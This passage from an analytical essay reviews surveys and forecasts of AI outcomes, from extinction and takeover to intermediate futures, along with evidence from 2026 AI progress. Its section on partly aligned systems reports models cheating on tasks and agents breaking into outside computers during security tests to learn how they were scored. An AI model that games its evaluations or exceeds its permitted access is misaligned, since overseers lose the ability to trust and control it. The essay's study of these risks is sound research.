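Researchers also doubted the fast takeoff on which the older expectation depended. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, they gave a median 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI. For thirty years after HLMI, the median was 50% in 2016 and 60% in the later surveys. People who expect this transition to take decades have reason to expect a long period in which societies adapt and perhaps correct their mistakes.

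The surveys can't show whether researchers thought the value of the future would probably fall near one of two extremes, because respondents may have had different standards for a good outcome. A respondent might call a future with a single prosperous planet "extremely good", while MacAskill or Yudkowsky would consider it a terrible waste.

AI Impacts has a fourth wave of survey answers but has been slow to publish it. In July 2025, a forum user asked for newer surveys in AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The journal article published that October covers only the 2022 and 2023 surveys. By January 2026, AI Impacts had added a guide to its methods to its blog, but no new results. The series therefore ends before 2025, when the discussion of intermediate scenarios became most visible.

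### How much depends on the sample and the wording?

People give very different answers to similar questions in different settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a slightly altered AI Impacts question about extinction and disempowerment at a Harvard event on the subject. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the median among the AI researchers whom AI Impacts had surveyed. People who attend an event on existential risk are more worried than average, and AI had improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

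Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events in tournaments, are at the other end. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 88 of them to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
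| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| People attending a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment caused by AI | 40–60% |

Differences between the groups surveyed could explain most of the seemingly dramatic rise in pessimism when these results are put in date order. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes another set of forecasters, whom it loosely calls "junior AI professionals". Three quarters of them put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from HLMI above 10%, while only 38% of AI Impacts' 2023 respondents put it at 10% or more.

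Wording can matter even more. In an earlier experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public who answered in percentages put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5%. Others saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. AI researchers are more used to small probabilities, so the effect on them is probably weaker, but nobody has measured it.

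Some critics think that AI Impacts' questions encourage worry. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of how the survey framed its questions. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a team at University College London avoided this problem by asking over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries a question that didn't mention extinction: "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that the existential threat was not what generally worried the researchers.

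This is consistent with the 5% median. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is certain to cause fraud could reasonably name fraud as the bigger worry. People answer an open question with what they think of first, which may not be extinction even if they would give it a 5% chance when asked about it directly.

AI Impacts found a similar order of concerns in 2023, when it asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Among respondents, 86% were substantially or extremely concerned about false information, and 73% about authoritarian rulers using AI to control people. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share of respondents who were extremely concerned. But AI Impacts had not asked this question before, so the answers can't show whether concern about intermediate outcomes had grown.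 They also don't distinguish between scenarios that respondents consider likely and ones they consider especially terrible.

### Do experts form two camps?

The two groups Field described, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, may differ partly in what they have read. Field found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the main concepts in AI safety. Someone who has never encountered the argument that an AI would resist being switched off can't have considered and rejected it. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

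For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. The 25 interviews show that researchers disagree, but give only a rough idea of how common each view is.

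The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, found a sharper division about who will control AI. It asked 350 experts how widely the ability to develop frontier AI would have spread by 2035. Of these, 46% expected a few actors to still control it, 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to have it, and hardly anyone chose an answer in between. CFR suggests that the first group expects better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, while the second expects breakthroughs that make it smaller and cheaper.

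Answers to this question do cluster around two peaks, but the split is unrelated to utopia or extinction. Both answers are compatible with almost any intermediate outcome. A few companies could support a dictatorship or compete under democratic laws, and dozens of states with powerful AI could trade peacefully or fight.

The AI Impacts data also count against the idea that optimists and pessimists about AI form two closed camps. About half of the optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and about half of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

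### What do safety specialists expect?

People who work on AI safety are the most important group for this question, because many of them used to expect either utopia or extinction. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance about several scenarios, including a superintelligence that takes over, the two parts of "What failure looks like", war and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably about which was most likely, with no clear favourite.

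That result shows that a single sudden takeover was no longer the dominant scenario by 2021. But respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then say how it happened, so someone who gave every scenario equal weight could still have expected either catastrophe or utopia and nothing in between.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, polled the people attending. The published results cover 59 of them. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The most common were between 20% and 29%, but a smaller group answered 50% or more, including nine people who answered 70% or more.

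These answers are not forecasts of extinction or utopia. One participant put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Others would not call it disempowerment if AI systems were in charge but human values still shaped the future. Like any p(doom), the answers don't show how participants divided the remaining probability.

The poll is more informative about priorities. Participants said whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into several problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

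| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Better futures, which means making a surviving civilisation go well | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Of the 59 participants, 43 wanted more work on human takeover. Participants slightly preferred less work on misaligned AI, but this came almost entirely from those who did not expect AGI until after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more. When participants chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen. Advocacy and government policy were among the most popular choices.

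A commenter whom others called Jan objected to presenting these results as the views of "leaders and key thinkers". Jan said the organisers had chosen people who largely agreed with one cluster of effective altruist organisations, which represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. According to Jan, the organisers then gave these people memos by prominent members of that cluster, some of which promoted work on human takeover, and asked for their opinions. Jan thought the poll mostly amplified existing voices.

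The organiser who replied agreed that the agenda and popular memos had stressed human takeover, and that some people had answered after reading them. But the organiser said that the memos were soon ordered by attendees' votes, and that many people had probably answered before reading much. The organiser also thought it fair for a meeting about existential risk to select people who worried about it. That is a reasonable defence of the invitations, but it doesn't make the sample representative. Another commenter listed five groups with distinct views, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee estimated that about half of the five were decently represented.

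Jan was also unsurprised by the negative score for misaligned AI. Some participants may have wanted more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where increasing one item meant cutting another. A few people assuming a fixed budget could easily produce an average of −0.14.

The poll took place only once, a more basic problem that even a perfect sample would not fix. It shows that in early 2026 many safety leaders wanted more work on intermediate outcomes, but it doesn't show what they would have said in 2016 or whether their expectations had ever clustered around utopia and extinction.

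### A panel that answers more than once

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to solve this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. So far it covers only about a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first question that the panel answered twice, in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. The question was how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9, and level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

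| Group | Mean rating, 2025 | Mean rating, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 who answered both times. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The share of experts who considered level 8 (something like electricity) the most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

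The scale measures how much AI changes the world, so extinction and utopia would presumably both belong at level 10. Someone could therefore go from expecting one to expecting the other without changing their rating. The answers still limit how likely experts thought the two extremes were. In 2026, they gave level 10 by 2040 an average probability of 11%, which leaves about 89% for neither extreme happening by then, if both belong at that level. These answers are little help in understanding people who expect a transformation later in the century. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it around 2050, by the panel's definition.

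The institute separately asked how AI would affect the United States over the next twenty years. About 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected the effect to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. The institute had no earlier answers to compare with these.

### Rapid progress without utopia

In two further rounds, the panel imagined different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. AI is a capable assistant if progress is slow, and matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work if it is rapid. These forecasts are useful because many early writers thought that machines as powerful as those in the rapid scenario would soon bring utopia or extinction.

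The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' forecasts of harm from AI. If progress is rapid, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If progress is slow, the chance is 2%. Experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that rapid progress leads at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies to become authoritarian by 2040. With no assumption about speed, they expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two.

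The next round was about benefits. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 95 by 2100 if progress was rapid, and to 85 if it was slow. Rapid progress would also cut annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 500,000 in 2050. Average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, would rise only from 5.44 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, whatever the speed of progress.

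The median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. At that rate, an economy doubles in about 14 years, whereas even Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires it to double in four. Experts gave growth of 10% or more only a one-in-ten chance.

Together, these answers describe an intermediate future in which people live longer, get richer and feel much as they do now, while facing a serious but less than even risk of mass death or authoritarian rule. Experts gave these answers even after assuming that AI would equal the best humans within four years.

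The respondents' explanations give some support to the objection that the experts just extended existing trends and didn't take the assumption of superintelligence seriously. They often defended forecasts of flat life satisfaction by pointing out that the financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly changed it, though neither event resembles machines that can do every job. But many forecasters also explained why the gains would be limited or uneven, for example because poor countries lack good health systems.

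These medians can also hide two-peaked forecasts. An expert who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe might have expected something close to paradise otherwise.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

According to the panel's first report, from November 2025, the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. These probabilities appeared to show how much weight to give each set of forecasts.

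*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would have answered 23% while expecting most of the panel to choose another scenario.

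The criticism had begun with the scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected AI to stop improving in 2025 had no separate option. The critic worried that this would make respondents treat considerable progress as the minimum.

A co-author of the report, speaking personally, replied that anyone who expected even less progress could choose the slow scenario as the "best match", and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The co-author also defended asking people to predict each other's answers, which researchers do to reward accuracy on questions with no objective answer, but agreed that the report should describe the results more clearly. By early December, the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert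 expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

The correction matters for anyone who wants an overall forecast. The panel's estimates of catastrophe and growth depend on how fast AI progresses, but the 23% can't supply the missing probability. (The dispute doesn't affect the ratings on Silver's scale, where experts gave a probability for each level.)

### Changed priorities

AI researchers' priorities have changed more clearly than their probability estimates. In AI Impacts' surveys, the share who thought society should give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, although the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years. Researchers may have come to think that safety research was more likely to work, that AI would arrive sooner, or that other people were neglecting the problem.

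Neglect alone can lead a specialist to recommend working on a less likely danger. Suppose a safety specialist gives misaligned AI a 20% chance of taking over and a human dictator with AI a 5% chance. If 1,000 people work on the first danger and 50 on the second, there are 0.02 percentage points of risk per person working on misaligned AI and 0.1 per person working on dictatorship. The specialist could advise the next recruit to work on preventing dictatorship while still thinking misaligned AI is four times as likely to take over. One participant in the summit poll said their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected.

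Opinions about slowing AI down may also have changed. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current speed and 38% chose faster. In the University College London survey from the summer of 2024, four in ten researchers thought that people shouldn't develop AI as quickly as possible, and 29% thought they should (Tech Brew, 2025). Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

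The figures rise from 35% to 40% to more than half, which doesn't establish a trend because each comes from a different question put to a different group. They also don't show what people were afraid of. A researcher could want a pause to prevent extinction, or to give schools and employers time to adjust.

There is even less data on what people write about. No count of publications by topic seems to exist, so the share of writing on AI risk that dealt with sudden takeover, gradual disempowerment or lock-in in any given year is unknown. A useful count would sort everything from the same journals, conferences and forums by topic each year. It would report shares as well as totals because the whole field has grown, and papers on gradual disempowerment could multiply no faster than papers on misaligned superintelligence. Even a larger share would not show that writers had come to think an outcome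 more likely, because they often choose a subject for its novelty.

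## What changed people's minds?

Few people have explained in writing what changed their expectations about AI. Of those who have, some cite the behaviour of real systems, some cite an argument, and some give no single cause. Any account of why the wider discussion turned towards intermediate outcomes is therefore mostly inference.

Christiano and Drexler described slower and multipolar failures in 2018 and 2019, and Kulveit and colleagues released "Gradual Disempowerment" in January 2025, so nothing AI systems did in 2026 can have prompted their work. The events of 2026 may have changed minds since, and they can still help show whether these writers were right.

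### What authors say moved them

*Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* (2024) argues that language models made one old idea of how AI would work look outdated. Bostrom had imagined programmers writing a formal criterion for success and a machine searching until it met it. The essay calls this "a clear relic" of a time when people could most easily imagine advanced AI as a machine that scores every outcome and pursues the highest score. By 2024, a programmer could describe the code they wanted in ordinary language. This may explain why fewer people now fear a machine that takes one instruction too literally. But a machine that understands its instructions might still disobey them, or it might follow instructions from a dictator.

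Statements from 2026 are mostly about the speed of AI progress. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described the evidence that would make its author expect powerful AI much sooner. The author doubted that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive, and guessed that the overall pace of progress would double once AI sped up the human work about fivefold.

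In November, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He made only "minor updates" himself, because he already expected something similar. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Scott Alexander wrote in *My AI Opinions* (2026) that he had not changed his mind since *AI 2027*. His p(doom) is still 20%, although he now sees a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to pause AI development. On its own, that would lower the figure to about 12%. He leaves it at 20% partly because he thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that were already safer, and partly because a pause might only postpone the danger. He also admits that he may be too attached to a number that doesn't sound "too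 high or too low".

His 20% is the chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. The total risk is 20% + (80% × 30%) = 44%, and more than half of it comes from these other causes.

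Two undated essays describe slower changes. *The Education of a Doomer* describes a shift from expecting people to stay in control, if they wanted to and solved alignment, to expecting them to hand over power voluntarily because the machines will be wiser and more pleasant to deal with. It attributes the shift to many small observations and a growing cynicism about how much people value autonomy. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin admits that she "seriously underrated the AI industry", for example by doubting that AI could train industrial robots. She still thinks current models lack the kind of agency they would need to protect themselves and gather resources.

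None of these writers says that something an AI system did led them to replace a two-peaked forecast with a spread-out one. Lovre lists gradual progress and jagged abilities as reasons for a spread-out forecast, but doesn't mention ever holding a two-peaked one. Arguments have changed some estimates, though not always in a hopeful direction. After publishing his notes on AI takeover, Greenblatt raised one of his estimates, which made his forecast grimmer.

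### How much should an observation count?

An observation should change a forecast only if it is more likely under one competing view than another. Suppose someone is 80% confident that one project will suddenly get far ahead, and then sees several companies stay level for a year. If such a year had a 60% chance of happening under their view and a 90% chance under the alternative, their confidence should fall to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.18), or about 73%. Both sides expected close competition before any intelligence explosion, so a year of it should change few minds by much.

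Epoch AI analysed forecasts that 421 people had made about AI progress in 2025. People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted that year's results about as well as people who expected it later, so neither group had much reason to adopt the other's views. The median forecast for the top score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. But the forecasters underestimated how much three leading companies would earn, expecting $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 when the true figure was $30.4 billion.

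### Progress in many steps

AI progress so far mostly fits the gradual improvement that Christiano predicted. Companies have released a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The pace picked up in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to models that reason before answering.

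The best evidence on the other side is ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra*, which the foundation's Greg Kamradt called a substantial leap. The score depends partly on the setup. The foundation later measured GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

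A score can jump even when the underlying ability improves smoothly. Suppose a puzzle requires 20 correct moves in a row. A model that gets each move right 80% of the time will solve about 1% of such puzzles. At 95% it will solve 36%, and at 99% it will solve 82%. The ARC-AGI-3 results are therefore consistent with gradual progress, but they make gradual progress less reassuring. If a cyberattack or takeover also requires many correct steps, its chance of success could rise just as suddenly.

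The overall index may have jumped too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's own estimates to find a gain of about eight points between February and April 2026, when the company previewed its Mythos model. Such a gain used to take about six months. The size of the acceleration depends heavily on when it is assumed to have started. The index rose 1.86 times as fast as before if the acceleration began with the release of Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. The writer warns that the scores were read from a graph by eye.

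### Several developers at the front

The older expectation required one project to get far ahead, but in 2026 the leading companies stayed close. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Before the acceleration, the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year, and at that rate a two-point gap equaled about seven weeks of progress. In November their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were again nearly level at the top.

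But the index covers only models that outsiders can test. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have more powerful unreleased models and far more computing power to run them. A company could therefore have a large lead that the public scores don't show. The top of the index has also been less crowded in the past, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's record run as the highest-scoring model.

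These results are good evidence that no company had a large lead over the others by late 2026, but weaker evidence about what would happen if one company automated its research first. Two American companies having similar products is also very different from many countries holding power.

### Uneven abilities

Models that are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others need people to fill the gaps, which gives workers and governments more influence while the gaps last. The gaps were still large in 2026. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong (2026) then reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models had met the standard for an employee on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

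The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tested AI on freelance projects that paid professionals had already completed. Human judges decided whether the AI's work was at least as good as the professionals'.

| Test | What the score measures | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Performance in unfamiliar environments | Under 1%, March 2026 | 79%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
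| Freelance projects | Share done at least as well as by a professional | 2.5%, when the test came out | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 |
| Epoch AI's own work | Average share of the marking criteria met | 65%, October 2026 | 82%, Claude Fable 5.2 |

The gaps are closing, but at different speeds. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index, but scored 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Epoch AI also found that models playing a complex board game repeatedly struggled to learn from experience, a skill that most jobs require.

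Uneven abilities make an intermediate future more likely only if the weaknesses would slow AI down. An AI that is bad at graphic design but excellent at improving AI could still start an intelligence explosion, and later versions might not be bad at anything. Current models appear to be strongest at mathematics and programming, which are both very important for AI research.

### Partly aligned systems

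Early writers feared that nobody could teach a machine the full complexity of human values. Alexander thinks language models already know those values fairly well, and finds current models "surprisingly friendly and non-plotting". He also cites experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave worse in many others. He finds this hopeful, because training a model to behave well in some ways may also improve its behaviour in others.

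He estimates a 20% chance that unstoppable AIs would want to eliminate humanity, assuming companies put as much effort into safety as they do now. If they did only what ordinary commercial incentives required, he would put the chance at 50%. He admits he is more optimistic than most alignment specialists, perhaps because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

Models also cheat on tasks, and in 2026 systems from several companies broke into outside computers during security tests. METR investigated the July incident at OpenAI and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. A system that reliably respected other people's property would not have broken in. OpenAI responded by designing a new test based on the incident, and described GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model.

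These failures fit an intermediate expectation better than either extreme, because the systems couldn't be trusted to serve people but weren't patiently plotting against them either. Alexander thinks erratic systems could provide a warning before it is too late, and gives a 50% chance of a disaster that frightens people about AI as much as the September 11 attacks frightened them about terrorism. The break-ins fell well short of such a disaster. They also can't show how a more capable system would behave, especially an influence-seeking one like those Christiano described.

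### AI that does AI research

The strongest evidence for the older expectation of utopia or extinction comes from inside the laboratories. Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic got this figure. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 types at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did each type of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated it. "Leads" means that AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work but did none of it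 entirely alone. Because Claude rated its own role, the rapid rise may be more reliable than the exact level.

If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else became faster, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate of a doubling therefore requires large gains in the work that people and AI do together. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, so part of the apparent speed-up may be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

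In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

People who expected intermediate outcomes mainly because they thought AI would improve slowly should now expect them less, though those who had other reasons may not need to. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic has sketched. In the first, which Anthropic considers unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, AI develops its successors without people. In the third, people stay in charge while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks it is on this third path, and warns that such power could bring authoritarian surveillance and manipulation tailored to each individual. Fast progress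 could therefore also lead to a bad intermediate outcome.

### New people in the discussion

The social explanations rest mostly on inference, because people rarely write that they changed their minds to fit in with colleagues or to win a grant.

Perhaps hardly anyone changed their mind, and the average view shifted because new people joined the discussion. Suppose 100 early writers give intermediate outcomes a 10% chance, then 100 newcomers from policy, economics and mainstream machine learning join and give those outcomes a 60% chance. The average rises from 10% to 35% although nobody has changed their forecast. Many people did join after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they would naturally think about labour markets, institutions and elections.

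Newcomers to AI aren't always moderate. Most of Epoch AI's 421 forecasters had five or fewer years' experience in AI, yet the group was more worried about extremely bad outcomes than AI Impacts' respondents were. They were recruited largely through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, so they don't represent all newcomers. People who study a slow process can also be very pessimistic. David Duvenaud, a computer science professor, co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", and Wiblin's summary of Duvenaud's August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours gives his probability of doom by 2100 as 70–80%.

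A panel like LEAP could show whether expectations shifted because people changed their minds or because new people joined the field, but it would have to run for many years and also follow those who joined later. If arguments caused the shift, early members' forecasts should move, especially among those who had read the arguments. If newcomers caused it, the forecasts of both early members and newcomers should stay roughly where they started.

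Newcomers could also change what everyone else is willing to write. Rudolf and Florence think visions of the good future shrank partly because people working on policy avoided science-fiction scenarios "to look less weird", and partly because advances in AI drew attention to concrete machine learning research. This would make the extremes less visible in print even if nobody had come to think them less likely. Comparing anonymous forecasts with signed articles by the same people could show whether their beliefs had changed too.

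### Politics and concentrated power

Political events may have made a human takeover easier to imagine. Tech Jack Solutions reports that on 12 June 2026, Anthropic took two of its most capable models offline within hours of a US government directive, three days after launching them. People worried about dictatorship could see this as proof that a government can control the most powerful AI with one order, which could also reassure people worried about misaligned AI.

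Earlier events may have lowered the fear of extinction. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* notes that proposed regulators never received much of the authority people wanted to give them, partly because politics changed. Meanwhile, developers trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level once thought dangerous, and released some of them for anyone to download. The writer had always thought the existential danger fanciful, so the essay is evidence of a change in public mood rather than in the writer's own view. The safety of these models also doesn't show that larger ones will be safe.

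The directive can't explain the summit poll in which safety leaders asked for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, because it came four months later. If politics was the main cause of concern about dictatorship, that concern should have grown soon after particular events, and most in the countries where they happened. It should also fade if a less threatening government takes office. If people were instead persuaded by the argument that obedient machines remove the need for obedient soldiers, their concern should have grown after that argument was published and should depend little on who is in power.

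### Funders, institutes and neglected topics

A few organisations have a large influence on what specialists discuss. Forethought published several of the most detailed recent works on lock-in. The organisers of the February summit chose whom to invite and circulated memos on human takeover before the poll. Alexander thinks AI safety funders have so much money that arguments about which cause deserves a grant are really about something else, such as a funder's reputation. If he is right, work on intermediate outcomes didn't have to take money from work on extinction, but funders could still decide which subjects seemed respectable.

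Work concentrated in one institute is hard to interpret, because an institute may change its staff's opinions or hire people who already agree with it. The order of events would help show which happened. If researchers had published similar views before they received a grant or a job, the money probably supported a change that argument had already caused. If their views changed soon afterwards, and the views of people without such support didn't, the funders' agenda would be the better explanation, especially if the researchers returned to their earlier views after they left.

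Researchers also look for subjects that others have missed. In July 2026 Epoch AI advertised an article on "the missing half" of debates about the future of AI, and in November Kapoor and colleagues called their position "the missing quadrant". These phrases don't prove that the writers chose their subjects for novelty, since a neglected subject can also be important. But after two decades of work on a single misaligned superintelligence, a new researcher could more easily say something original about law, property or the incentives of governments.

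If people took up intermediate scenarios mainly because few others were studying them, interest should decline as more people enter the field, even if the estimated probabilities stay the same. Interest should also be weaker among forecasters who have no papers to publish. If the arguments were persuasive, those forecasters should have changed their minds too, and people should keep taking intermediate outcomes seriously even after many others are studying them.

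## Is the value of the future itself all or nothing?

If the future will be either close to the best possible or nearly worthless, then the main question about a dictatorship, a world run by benevolent machines or a society that muddles through is which of those two results it leads to. This view fits Bostrom's Maxipok rule, under which anyone acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

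### The condition behind Maxipok

In *Existential Risks FAQ*, Bostrom (2013) bases the rule on how many people could live in the future. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would then save 10¹⁴ lives in expectation. Settling space would make these numbers far larger.

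In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, the philosopher Beckstead (2013) agreed that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously, but denied that this is a reason to focus only on existential risk. By the same arithmetic, making each of those 10¹⁶ lives 1% better would also be worth 10¹⁴ lives.

Bostrom answered that existential risk is most useful as a concept if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into "two distinct categories", very good and very bad, a condition his critics now dispute. He thought the concept less useful if equally plausible scenarios range smoothly from one to the other. MacAskill and Assadi quote this remark in *Beyond Existential Risk*, apparently from Bostrom's 2013 "Reply to Beckstead", which is in their references.

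### Two ways to improve the future

MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the average value of the future if people avoid it. The letter x stands for the action, and b for a baseline in which somebody simply wastes the same time or money. If a catastrophe leaves the future worth nothing, then

change in expected value = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

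The first part, existential impact, comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, comes from making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without this government is worth 1, the effect of creating it is

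(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The government makes the future worse on average, yet anyone who followed Maxipok to the letter would support it.

The example depends on the assumption that the government would lower the value of the future by 5%. If the loss were only 0.5%, the government would be worth having, as Maxipok implies. If the loss were 95%, the government would itself be an existential catastrophe, and someone following Maxipok would rightly oppose it. The rule goes wrong when the loss is greater than 1% but not drastic. How much this matters depends on how often real choices lead to losses of that size.

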